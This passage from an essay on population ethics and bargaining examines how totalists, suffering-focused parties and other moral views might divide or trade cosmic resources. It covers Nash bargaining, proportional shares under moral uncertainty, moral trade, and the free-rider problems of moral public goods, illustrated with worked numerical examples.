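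A party with more to offer can get a larger share than its power alone would give it. In another of Tomasik's examples, one party wants to make paperclips and has twice the power of a rival that wants to make staples, so a power-weighted split would give the staple-maker a third of the resources. But if the staple-maker can design staples that hold paperclips inside them, and the paperclip-maker has no similar favour to offer, the staple-maker can demand more than a third in return for using the design.

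With three or more parties, no single formula is as well accepted as it is with two. Tomasik cites a comparison of three extensions of bargaining theory, each of which can divide the gains differently. Smaller groups can also leave the general agreement and make their own. In a dispute over empty galaxies, for example, the suffering-focused party and those who love untouched nature might get more from a separate alliance than from a compromise with the totalists.

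### When splitting gains nothing over a lottery

Tomasik's compromise works because the two sides care about different animals. Suppose instead that two parties want identical galaxies for different purposes. Each values its share in proportion to the number of galaxies in it and does not care what the other does with the rest. If the first party gets a fraction *s* of the galaxies, its score is 100*s* and the other's is 100(1 − *s*), so the total is always 100.

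With odds of 20 to 80, the fallback is again worth (20, 80). Those scores add up to 100, so one party can gain only if the other loses. The Nash solution gives them 20 and 80 per cent of the galaxies, in proportion to their chances, and neither is better off than with a lottery at the same odds. They would still avoid the losses from an actual fight.

A weighted version of the Nash solution gives the same shares even if both parties would get nothing without a deal. If the first party has bargaining weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, it maximises *s*^*w* × (1 − *s*)^(1 − *w*), which peaks at *s* = *w*. Both parties are much better off than without a deal, but a lottery that gives everything to the first with probability *w* and to the second with probability 1 − *w* would be worth just as much to them.

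For parties like these, the case for splitting has to rest on something else, such as fairness, the cost of conflict or distrust of whoever runs the lottery. The case is much stronger for a party that needs little, such as Tomasik's example of someone who wants one immortal copy of herself. He compares a guaranteed share for her to insurance, which can benefit both sides even if only the buyer is risk-averse.

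### Proportional shares under moral uncertainty

People who are torn between moral views face a similar choice. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent confidence in a moral theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations. Lloyd thinks it is appropriate for her to split the money between the two causes in those proportions. His approach treats each moral theory as the owner of a share of her resources proportional to her confidence in it, and then lets the theories trade.

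Under most rival approaches, she would give everything to global health. She would do so if she acted on the theory she finds most probable, or if she averaged the theories' scores. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for its preferred cause is worth five times as much as a dollar for the other. If *h* per cent of the money goes to health, the result scores 100 + 4*h* on the health theory and 500 − 4*h* on the future theory. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when *h* is 100.

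An AI with 60 per cent confidence in the total view and 40 per cent in a suffering-focused one could follow Lloyd's rule and divide galaxies in that ratio. Applied to a whole society, the rule would use people's average confidence in each view, as in the credence row of the first table. This gives some weight to doubts that are lost in a headcount. If all 1,000 people had the same 60/40 split in confidence, and each used an equal share of galaxies according to the view they found more likely, every galaxy would go to the total view. Lloyd's rule would reserve 40 per cent of galaxies for the suffering-focused view.

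A sceptic might see this as just a habit of spreading things around. Lloyd mentions that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than such intuitions do. The example also illustrates why a division should not give every view an equal share regardless of its support. If critical-level theorists disagreed about where to set the critical level, they could register as four views and collect four shares.

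Proportional shares and the Nash solution can give different results when a party's needs are limited. Suppose a party with a 60 per cent chance of winning everything values a share *s* at √*s*, so that the first resources it receives matter most, while its rival values its own share linearly. A lottery is worth 0.6 to the first party and 0.4 to the second. If the lottery is the fallback when they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives the first party only about 48 per cent of the resources. That share is worth about 0.69 to it, which is better than the lottery but worse than the 60 per cent it would keep under Lloyd's rule, worth about 0.77. Totalists facing an easily satisfied party should therefore prefer Nash bargaining, while that party should prefer a proportional split.

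Both charities are good according to both of the banker's theories, which differ only on which charity is better. In population ethics, however, people with a suffering-focused view may consider the totalists' use of their 60 per cent harmful.

### Parties that prefer a lottery

Some parties should prefer the lottery to a guaranteed share. Tomasik imagines someone who believes that a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter available, half of it is worth (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4. A coin toss for all of it has an expected value of *M*²/2, twice as much. This party would need about 71 per cent of the matter to match the coin toss, since 0.71² is about a half. A rival with linear values would insist on at least 50 per cent, so no division could satisfy both.

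Tomasik thinks that parties with such increasing returns are rare, but averagists can be among them. In the earlier illustration with four shares, each unit of resources supported one person at +100 if the averagists held it, or 100 people with an average welfare of 1.93 if the totalists did. Suppose these two parties have 100 units between them and nobody else exists. An equal split creates 50 very happy people and 5,000 barely happy ones, so the world average is only 2.9. If a coin toss decides who gets everything, the average will be either 100 or 1.93, so the expected average is about 51. The averagists would need a guaranteed 99 per cent of the resources to do as well.

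The totalists would not mind the coin toss, because they also value the averagists' happy people and so expect a total welfare of 14,650 either way. Replacing the equal division with a lottery would therefore be a Pareto improvement, even before the parties trade. This depends on there being few people elsewhere. With a large enough outside population, averagists value additions almost linearly, as Tarsney and Thomas showed, and the lottery's advantage disappears.

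### Dividing by location

The discussion so far assumes that galaxies are interchangeable. In reality, parties may want different kinds of resources, in which case even parties with linear values can gain from trade. Tomasik suggests that paperclip-makers would want planets for their iron and carbon, while people who run simulations of happy lives would want stars for energy. Both could do better by trading planets for stars than if each took the same share of the planets as of the stars.

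*Stratified Utopia*, by Cleo Nardo, applies this idea to distance from Earth. Nardo's "mundane" values, such as attachment to family and sacred places, depend on nearby resources. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total welfare, are best served by as many resources as possible, wherever they are. Nardo imagines the cosmos divided into shells around Earth. The innermost shell resembles our world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. The outer shells contain simulated societies, non-human minds and, farthest out, matter arranged solely to maximise welfare.

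Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values and *y* the fraction of distant resources. Nardo assumes that the two sides' scores are

*U*ₘ = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*) for mundane values, and

*U*ₑ = *x* + 100*y* for exotic values.

If each side gets half of everything, both score 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the side with mundane values gets all the nearby resources and the side with exotic values gets all the distant ones, both score 100. The reverse assignment gives each side a score of 1. When the fallback is the equal split, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both give all the nearby resources to the mundane side and all the distant ones to the exotic side.

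Bargaining power has surprisingly little effect on the division here. Suppose that without a deal, a lottery would decide who gets everything, and mundane values would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning. The Nash solution would still give mundane values all the nearby resources, because those resources are worth so little to the other side. This remains true until the chance of mundane values winning falls to about 2 per cent. A rule for setting initial shares therefore need not be very accurate when parties want different things, but accuracy matters more when they want the same galaxies, because each percentage point one party gains comes from another.

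Nardo expects markets and even wars to produce a similar pattern, since each side would spend most on what it valued most. The same would be true of a single ruler who held both kinds of values. Even so, Nardo gives something like this arrangement only about a 5 per cent chance. The estimate is the product of four probabilities:

- 75 per cent that resources will go to whichever values care about them most
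- 50 per cent that mundane and exotic values will both be influential, to a similar degree, when the division happens
- 45 per cent that they will still want different resources at that time
- 30 per cent that the arrangement will last

Nardo calls the multiplication naive and says further thought could easily change the result. The third factor is especially relevant to population ethics. People with mundane values might ask AI systems to make them as rich as possible, or come to care about digital minds, and so start wanting distant galaxies too. Competition for status could have the same effect, though Nardo thinks it might concentrate on scarce property near Earth, just as rich people today don't try to own the largest mass of goods they can.

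Resources could instead be divided by time, with mundane values getting everything for the first million years and exotic values getting everything afterwards. Nardo prefers to divide them by location, partly because mundane values can also extend into the far future. A parent may want her descendants to go on living ordinary lives, and a believer may want a holy site to last. Neither would accept an agreement that eventually let someone convert the Earth to other uses.

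A commenter objected that some people see each other's ideals as harmful. One person may see the natural world as full of horrific suffering, while another sees life in an environment entirely managed by AI as a kind of torture. The commenter thought that such people could not compromise, and that any real proposal for dividing the universe had to deal with them. Nardo replied that the conflict depends on what people value. Those who consider nature a hell, such as Tomasik, usually care about the scale of suffering, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. Nardo admitted to having no good answer for someone who cared only about whether any suffering existed on Earth, but thought this rare. Disputed holy sites seemed a more common problem. For example, some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa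 Mosque were removed to make room for it.

The commenter was not persuaded, and answered that people like Tomasik and people who see intrinsic value in nature both exist, so someone would lose in any future. Nardo's reply may work for Earth, but totalists and suffering-focused parties would still care most about the same distant galaxies. Under the equal split in Nardo's example, exotic values control half of the distant resources. If totalists hold those values and the other side leaves its half empty, moving to the stratified arrangement doubles both the territory that totalists settle and the amount of misery in distant galaxies, while both scores in the example rise from 50.5 to 100.

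## Trade between totalists and suffering-focused parties

Totalists want more galaxies, while a suffering-focused party mainly wants totalists to use theirs differently. Each party therefore controls something that matters more to the other, so they can bargain over both who owns the galaxies and how totalists use their share.

### Ord's theory of moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) introduced the general idea with a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat because it is convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty for as long as Paul eats no meat. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria roughly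 doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are not making a moral trade, even if both think the swap makes the world better, because it depends on their different needs. A moral trade is *pure* if both sides think the result is morally better, and *mixed* if only one does, as when someone pays a stranger to give up meat. A deal between totalists and a suffering-focused party would be pure, since totalists want more galaxies in order to support more happy lives.

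People who oppose each other on one issue can still trade if they agree on something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, but both would prefer that Oxfam receive the whole $2,000. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each then values the two political donations together as much as $500 for their own side, so each prefers the Oxfam donation if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side. Totalists and negative utilitarians similarly disagree about whether to fill galaxies but agree that suffering is bad.

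Sometimes no simple joint plan suits both sides. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on a Sunday afternoon, although each would rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. They could toss a coin to choose a project, but it is usually better for both if they choose one and its owner redirects some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. Totalists and suffering-focused parties could compensate each other with stars and planets in the same way.

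### Suffering as pollution

Tomasik applies the idea to future computing. Many groups may want to run learning programs, and some parts of those programs, which he calls suffering subroutines, may suffer. The groups don't want this suffering, which is a by-product. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, such subroutines might resemble the pain programs in human brains closely enough to count as suffering, and their owners might use them widely anyway if they cared more about profit and power than about compassion.

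Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians could make a deal with these groups to use algorithms that do not suffer, even if those algorithms take slightly more resources to run. In exchange, the groups would get stars and planets that the negative utilitarians would otherwise have controlled, or had some chance of controlling.

This reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose smoke from a factory does $100 of damage to a nearby laundry, and a filter would cost $60. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can offer it between $60 and $100 to install the filter, and both will be better off. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory will install the filter at its own expense, because permission to pollute would cost it at least $100. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays. The argument assumes that everyone knows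 who has which rights and that bargaining takes little time or money.

If a division of resources lets every owner use its share as it likes, totalists may create minds that suffer, and the suffering-focused party has to pay them not to. A rule against creating such minds would shift the burden to totalists. Intermediate rules are also possible, as in another of Tomasik's examples, where a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the algorithm, and the legislature eventually allows it only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the uses that matter most to it, and most of the suffering ends.

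### A worked example

In this illustration with invented figures, a totalist party and a negative utilitarian party each have 50 units of resources. The totalists' most efficient minds produce 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering per unit of resources, for a net welfare of 9. They could instead create minds that never suffer, which produce 8.5 units of happiness per unit. The negative utilitarians would create no minds with their share.

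| Arrangement | Totalists' resources | Total welfare | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Suffering-free minds, no payment | 50 | 425 | 0 |
| Suffering-free minds, payment of 3 | 53 | 450.5 | 0 |
| Suffering-free minds, payment of 40 | 90 | 765 | 0 |

If the totalists received nothing in return, switching to suffering-free minds would lose them half a unit of welfare per unit of resources, or 25 in all. Each extra unit of resources would give them 8.5 units of welfare, so they gain from the trade if they receive more than 25 ÷ 8.5, or about 2.9 units of resources. A transfer of 40 units raises their total welfare from 450 to 765, and the switch still eliminates all the suffering. The negative utilitarians keep 10 units, which they could use to work out how to reduce suffering. Tomasik thinks this is mainly what they would want computing power for.

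The agreement has to cover the 40 transferred units as well as the totalists' original 50. If the totalists used suffering-free minds only in their original share and their usual minds in the transferred units, there would be 40 units of suffering, only 10 fewer than without a deal.

The same deal would work if the parties had not yet divided anything and expected to fight for all 100 units, each with an even chance of winning. The totalists would then expect half of 900, or 450, and the negative utilitarians would expect half of 100 units of suffering, or 50.

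Any transfer of between about 2.9 and 50 units from the negative utilitarians to the totalists leaves both sides at least as well off as without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the negative utilitarians transfer *T* units and have no other use for their resources, this product is (8.5*T* − 25) × 50, which grows until they have given everything away. The formula therefore favours the party that can benefit from more resources. In practice, the negative utilitarians have good reasons to transfer less, since they may need to give resources to other groups, and each unit they transfer is another place where minds could suffer if the totalists break their promise.

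The deal can work even if suffering-free minds are much less efficient than the others. If they produced only 7.5 per unit of resources, the totalists would need 10 units from the negative utilitarians. At 6 they would need 25, and at 4.5 they would need all 50. Even at 4, the negative utilitarians could give the totalists their entire share in return for the totalists using suffering-free minds on that share and on 40 of their own original 50 units, which would reduce suffering from 50 to 10.

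A small party can also achieve a lot. With the original figures, one transferred unit gives the totalists 8.5 units of welfare, enough to offset what they lose by switching 17 units to suffering-free minds. In the earlier invented society, the suffering-focused party had only 2 per cent of the resources under the wealth and power rules. If totalists held the other 98 per cent, there would be 98 units of suffering. By giving up its 2 units, the party could get the totalists to switch 34 of their own, which would reduce suffering to 64. A party with 5 units could reduce it from 95 to 10. These are the best possible terms for the suffering-focused party, since they leave the totalists no better off.

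### The limit on gains from hybrid goods

Forethought is pessimistic about trade between two views that are both linear in resources. Both parties could gain from a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that scores well on both views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might create a society whose members have both. But the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific, so a compromise may achieve little on either. Trade can be especially hard between parties with similar values. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have no hybrid available, while either could easily trade with an environmentalist.

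Even a perfect hybrid can at most double what each of two parties with equal resources gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of one person who values pleasure and another who values freedom, each controlling a galaxy. Without trade, each gets one galaxy's worth of value. If they filled both galaxies with a kind of society that was 99.999 per cent as good as possible on both views, each would get almost two galaxies' worth. A hundredfold gain would require a good that was nearly optimal on 100 different views, which probably doesn't exist in most cases. Forethought expects larger gains from moral public goods, which many parties value at least a little.

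In the worked example, suffering-free minds are a very good hybrid because they are 94 per cent as good as the totalists' first choice and, for a negative utilitarian, as good as empty space. The totalists gain by a factor of 1.7, from 450 to 765, which is within Forethought's limit. But the limit assumes that each party starts with something valuable in its own share and neither gains nor loses from the other's. The negative utilitarians start with nothing of value in their own share and a loss of 50 from the totalists'. The deal eliminates that loss in exchange for resources they hardly need, and a change from −50 to 0 can't be expressed as a multiple. The most they can gain depends on how much suffering the totalists would otherwise cause, which could be far more than the negative utilitarians could prevent by keeping their own share empty.

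The comparison looks less dramatic on the scale Tomasik uses for contests, where 0 is complete defeat and 100 is complete victory. Both parties start at 50, and the deal with a payment of 40 moves the totalists to 85 and the negative utilitarians to 100. This pair is unusual in coming close to complete victory for both parties, since most pairs of linear views would fall far short of that. With unequal shares, the smaller party can gain proportionally much more, as the buyer with 2 units does when it moves from 2 to 36.

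### Broken promises

Suppose the totalists take the payment, but some of their resources go back to supporting minds that suffer. The negative utilitarians are still better off than without a deal if total suffering stays below 50. With a payment of 40, the totalists have 90 units of resources, so up to about 56 per cent of them could go back to this use at the original rate of 1 unit of suffering each. But these minds might suffer more than the original ones, perhaps because nobody is monitoring them. If each unit of resources used this way produced 5 units of suffering, the negative utilitarians would gain only if less than about 11 per cent went back.

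| Payment | Total welfare if totalists comply | Highest tolerable relapse, 1 suffering per unit | Highest tolerable relapse, 5 suffering per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 450.5 | 94% | 19% |
| 10 | 510 | 83% | 17% |
| 40 | 765 | 56% | 11% |
| 50 | 850 | 50% | 10% |

A suffering-focused party that distrusts the totalists should offer them little more than the minimum they would accept, even if it has no other use for its resources. Smaller offers are safer because they leave more space empty.

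The totalists would have a reason to cheat, because once they had all 90 units, returning to their usual minds would raise total welfare from 765 to 810. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, the totalists should break the agreement if nobody could enforce it and their reputation would not suffer. The negative utilitarians are also consequentialists, but they are less tempted to withhold the resources because they have little use for them.

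Ord calls confidence that the other side is doing what it promised *factual trust*. Repeating the exchange many times can create it, because each side then has future deals to lose. The negative utilitarians could hand over a few units at a time and stop if they found violations. Escrow can also create it: each party deposits something that it forfeits if it breaks the deal. In the example, a deposit of just over 5 of their 90 units would deter the totalists from cheating if they were sure to be caught. Inspecting other galaxies is difficult, so the chance of detection might be low. If it were only 10 per cent, the deposit would have to exceed 50 units.

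### Whether suffering-free minds are possible

The totalists might keep their promise and still create minds that suffer. Tomasik considers replacing wild animals with lifelike robots, but thinks the robots would probably have to suffer to some degree to function successfully. Pain helps animals avoid damage and learn from mistakes, and robots may need something similar. He adds that designers might find gentler algorithms, and that robots without predators or competition for resources could manage with less emotional complexity.

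Even if such minds are possible, the parties may disagree about which minds qualify. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding 2020) defines suffering as a state of consciousness that feels bad overall, so a moment of sorrow within an agreeable experience does not count. Tomasik worries that parts of a program might suffer. A happy digital person whose learning subroutines suffered might satisfy a contract that used Vinding's definition but violate one that addressed Tomasik's concern. Totalists would prefer Vinding's looser definition because it would let them use more efficient designs.

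Buyers can treat this uncertainty much as they treat the risk of cheating. If they think there is a 30 per cent chance that all the supposedly suffering-free minds suffer at the original rate, they should expect 27 units of suffering after giving up 40 units of resources, which is still better than the 50 they would expect without a trade. At a 60 per cent chance they should expect 54, so they should refuse to give up 40, though giving up 3 would still be worthwhile. A mistake in the design would affect every galaxy that used it, whereas cheating might affect only some.

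### Parties that object to any new minds

The negative utilitarians in the example don't mind how many happy people the totalists create, but some suffering-focused parties would. *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues that greater computing power always increases the ability to create astronomical amounts of suffering, and that we can reduce this risk but never eliminate it. A party that takes this view would see the 40 extra units as dangerous even if it could trust the totalists today.

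Suppose such a party thinks that using one unit of resources to support minds of any kind is *a* times as bad as the one unit of suffering that the totalists' usual minds would add. If the party gives up *T* units of resources, the trade eliminates 50 units of suffering but fills *T* more units of space, so the party gains only if *a* is less than 50 ÷ *T*. This limit is 1.25 if the party gives up 40 units and about 17 if it gives up 3, so someone who strongly opposes new minds might still accept the smaller trade.

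The two sides cannot trade if the suffering-focused party cares only about how much space stays empty. The totalists would demand at least one of its galaxies for each of their own that they left empty, so the total number of empty galaxies would stay the same or fall.

A deal that suits both parties can be bad in the view of others, which Ord calls a negative moral externality. People who value untouched nature would lose 40 units of wilderness that the suffering-focused party had been protecting for its own reasons. Some critical-level theorists would think the new lives too poor to be worth adding. Ord thinks moral trade is very unlikely to make things worse overall if people of all views take part, partly because many deals will also please outsiders. His argument is less reassuring when two parties control most of the resources and make one enormous deal.

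### What would have happened without the deal

Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway. Ord uses the term *counterfactual trust* for confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing without the trade, and he considers the need for it a big problem for moral trade. Contracts cannot provide this trust, and people often don't know what they themselves would have done. Ordinary shoppers don't have this problem, because a greengrocer is very unlikely to give them vegetables for free.

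The risk of paying for a change that would happen anyway is severe when suffering-focused parties trade with totalists. Totalists already count suffering as bad and would use suffering-free minds without payment if these were more efficient. In the example, suffering-free minds produce 8.5 units of welfare and the usual ones 9. If a better design raised the first figure to 9.1, the totalists would switch without being paid, and a payment of 40 units would only fill 40 units of empty space. Buyers therefore need to know the relative efficiency of the two designs to within about 6 per cent, but the totalists know most about it and would profit from hiding any improvement.

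Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest between friends, or people of known moral character, who make agreements lasting perhaps a year. A permanent division of galaxies would be very different. Short contracts would let the parties revise the terms as designs improved, but would also give the totalists repeated chances to demand more.

Offers of payment can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. Ord's example is someone who starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to give it up. A totalist party might likewise develop designs that cause more suffering to raise the price of abandoning them, which comes close to extortion. Ord replies that people would stop making offers if they strongly believed they made things worse overall. This protects buyers only if they can tell when their offers are making things worse.

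### Sacred values

Some people may refuse to weigh suffering against other goods at all. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studied *sacred values*, which a moral community treats as infinitely important and so refuses to trade for ordinary goods. In one experiment, students from campus political groups were asked about routine purchases, such as food or a house, and about buying and selling things like human organs, votes and adoption rights. Their average outrage on a seven-point scale was 2.7 for the routine trades and 4.5 for the others. Libertarians were the exception, with hardly any outrage about either.

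In a second experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director. Some read that he could either save a five-year-old boy called Johnny or spend $1 million on the hospital's other needs. Others read that he had one liver and two dying boys. Participants thought better of the director if he deliberated for a long time between the two boys, but worse of him if he did so between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny. In the money case, average outrage was 1.5 if he chose Johnny quickly, 3.4 if he chose Johnny slowly, and 5.7 if he chose the money slowly.

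A suffering-focused party that gives up stars to prevent suffering resembles the director who spends the money on Johnny, so people might approve of the sacrifice. They would probably dislike the haggling. A party that insisted on giving up 3 units instead of 40 would seem to care about stars while minds were at risk, and totalists who demanded something in return for preventing suffering would look even worse.

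The parties would also have to agree on how much suffering to tolerate. Vinding asks whether extremely happy lives for 99.999999 per cent of 10³² people could justify lives full of extreme suffering for the rest. An agreement with that failure rate would spare nearly everyone, but 10²⁴ people would still have lives full of extreme suffering.

It may help to describe the exchange as one sacred value for another, since Tomasik says people seem more willing to compromise on a sacred value for another than for money. Totalists want stars only for the happy lives they can support, so they could honestly present the deal as happy lives in exchange for freedom from suffering. Ord suggests that a special currency that people could spend only on moral services might reduce the discomfort.

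Evidence on whether high stakes make people more flexible is mixed. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values (2017)* notes that most research concerns low-stakes settings, and argues that people must become more willing to compromise as stakes rise, since nobody can devote unlimited resources to every sacred cause. But *What Sustains Wars*, which draws on behavioural and brain studies of committed fighters, warns that material incentives could backfire with such people and that business-like negotiations would probably fail. A negative utilitarian, who already adds up suffering, may find it easier to set terms for a trade than someone who believes bargaining over torture is always wrong.

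Vinding, who generally favours cooperation, also worries that moral trades could harm a suffering-focused party's reputation. Studies have found that people trust consequentialists less than people who follow firm principles. A party that makes such trades may seem willing to compromise its principles, so others may become less willing to cooperate with it. He considers this a reason for some caution, though not a decisive one when the potential gains are large.

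### Evidence on people's willingness to trade

Ordinary people seem open to moral trade, at least in theory. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc describes two surveys of about 4,300 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. He asked them to imagine having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone with $100 for the opposing one. He then asked whether they would agree that both should instead give the money to a charity they both supported, such as a children's hospital. In the first survey, 86 per cent accepted when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and 73 per cent accepted when they were the two sides of the abortion debate.

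Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive by running the second survey in the last days of the campaign, including only Democrats and Republicans, and replacing the charity with public park conservation. Even so, 83 per cent accepted, including 78 per cent of strong partisans and 88 per cent of moderate ones. Acceptance barely depended on whether the other person was a moderate or a strong partisan.

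When Pelc asked about reservations in the first survey, the most common specific worry was that the other person would not keep the agreement. About 27 per cent chose it for the party donations and 23 per cent for the abortion donations. Only 4 per cent said the party deal would betray their beliefs, but 12 per cent said so about the abortion deal. This suggests that most people would worry more about enforcement than about the principle of trading, but would resist trades more on issues they regard as matters of life and death. Many would regard extreme suffering as such an issue.

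Pelc told some participants that members of Congress often trade votes, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made them less willing to accept a trade. The effect was strongest among people who judge acts by duties and rules, and it disappeared among those who judge them by consequences. This is mildly encouraging for a deal between totalists and negative utilitarians, who both judge acts by consequences. However, the first survey found only weak evidence that such people were more open to moral trade in general, and the second found none.

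No money changed hands in either survey, so agreeing cost participants nothing. Each person in the trades also gave up the same thing, whereas a suffering-focused party would be giving someone resources to stop doing harm. Participants might have reacted differently if the other person had demanded their $100 in return for not mistreating animals.

Real attempts at such trades have had limited success. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped people in different states swap votes, and thousands of people posted offers. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in return for a Nader supporter's vote for Gore in a swing state. A federal appeals court later ruled that such exchanges were legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before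 making any trades. Ord presumes it closed because of unresolved legal questions, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on whether the plan was lawful. Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved the plan and that the founder, who estimated the cost at $2 million, ran out of money.

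## Shared projects and limits that bind every share

A trade between two parties works because neither gets what it wants without giving something up. This may no longer hold when one side is made up of many separate people. In the earlier example, the negative utilitarians could give the totalists about 2.9 units of resources to switch all 50 of the totalists' units to suffering-free minds. Suppose the negative utilitarians are instead 50 separate people with one unit each. Each values a unit spent on her private plans at 1, and each unit of suffering prevented, wherever it happens, at 0.02. Someone who gives up her whole unit prevents 17 units of suffering, which is worth only 0.34 to her, so she keeps it. If all 50 people gave about 0.06 units each, they would prevent all 50 units of suffering, which is worth 1 to each of them. They would all gain, but none of them has a reason to contribute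 alone.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term *moral public good* for something that many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the relief of poverty benefited him equally whether he or someone else paid for it. The owners of a lighthouse can at least charge the ships that enter the harbour, but nobody can restrict the benefits of a misery-free galaxy to the people who paid for it.

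### A million galaxy owners

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) presents a thought experiment in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as a civilisation of flourishing people. Both values are linear in resources, and each owner values a galaxy of simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good.

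If a galaxy of copies is worth 1 to its owner, a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001 to every owner. Owners acting alone each choose copies and end up with 1. If they all choose the shared good, its million galaxies are worth 1,000 to each owner. This is far more than two equal parties can get from a hybrid good, which at best doubles the value for each, and nobody has to find a design that suits many ideals at once.

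But each owner would do better still if everyone else joined in and she did not. If she alone kept her galaxy for copies, she would get 1 from the copies and 999.999 from the other galaxies, for a total of 1,000.999, compared with 1,000 if she joined in. Choosing copies is better for her however many others join in, so without some way of coordinating, all the owners choose copies.

A second example adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and every good costs a dollar per unit. Someone who spends *x* on basics such as food and shelter and *y* on copies of herself, while the world spends *g* on the shared good, has a utility of

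√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

| Who decides | Basics | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who pool their spending | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone spends $400 on basics, after which another dollar of basics would add less than 0.025, and spends the rest on copies. When everyone coordinates, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to her. That is more than she gets from a dollar spent on copies, and more than she gets from a dollar spent on basics after the first $100.

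Each person values copies 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so pooling is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion people take part. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible, so it favours distributing power widely.

The initial division of resources affects who gains from pooling them. If everyone pools everything, someone who starts with a fraction *s* of all resources contributes to a pool 1/*s* times as large as her share. In the example with a million galaxies, someone who owned more than a thousandth of them would be better off keeping hers. Dividing resources according to wealth or power creates more such owners than dividing them equally.

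### Why contracts do not stop free-riding

Superintelligent AI might make contracts cheap to write and impossible to break, but a contract binds only the people who sign it, so others could free-ride. One solution is an *assurance contract*, under which signers pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but one person who is irrational or has been misjudged can stop the whole project.

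Requiring 90 per cent of people to sign is less fragile, but a signature then helps only if it brings the total to the threshold. If enough others sign anyway, the signer gains nothing by paying. Forethought models 1,000 people who value spending on the shared good at 1 per cent of the same spending on their private one. Each can sign a contract to pay $1 towards the shared good. If 900 sign, each person gets $9 worth of value. In equilibrium, each signs with about 89.5 per cent probability, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

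Larger groups can do better because they have more to gain. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1 per cent of the private one, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value the shared good at 0.001 per cent, the contract succeeds 0.001 per cent of the time, even though success would give each person $900 of value for $1.

*Dominant assurance contracts* also pay signers a small bonus if too few people sign. In theory organisers never have to pay it, but in practice they do about 33 per cent of the time, according to the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. The bonus makes signing more attractive in case the contract fails, but people are tempted to free-ride because they hope it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which matches people's donations, needs an outside source of money.

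Forethought cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that no voluntary mechanism can guarantee that everyone contributes to such a good. The proof covers only some kinds of one-round mechanism, and a scheme with several rounds might work. But advanced technology could create a new way to free-ride. Someone who expects to be asked for money could alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about the good. A totalist, for example, could turn herself into a presentist. The organiser would then leave her out, and others would pay for what she used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would pay. The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, but then organisers and contributors would race to commit first.

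One escape relies on evidential decision theory, an unusual theory of choice under which people should treat their own choices as evidence about what others who reason similarly will choose. If the universe or multiverse is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of such agents. Whether someone funds the shared good or free-rides, her choice is then evidence that many of them do the same, so even a dictator would have a reason to contribute. The size of the gain depends on how many of these agents share her moral goals compared with how many share her private ones, and writers at Forethought disagree about this. The argument doesn't apply to people who care only about what their choices cause.

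### Taxation and when pooling fails

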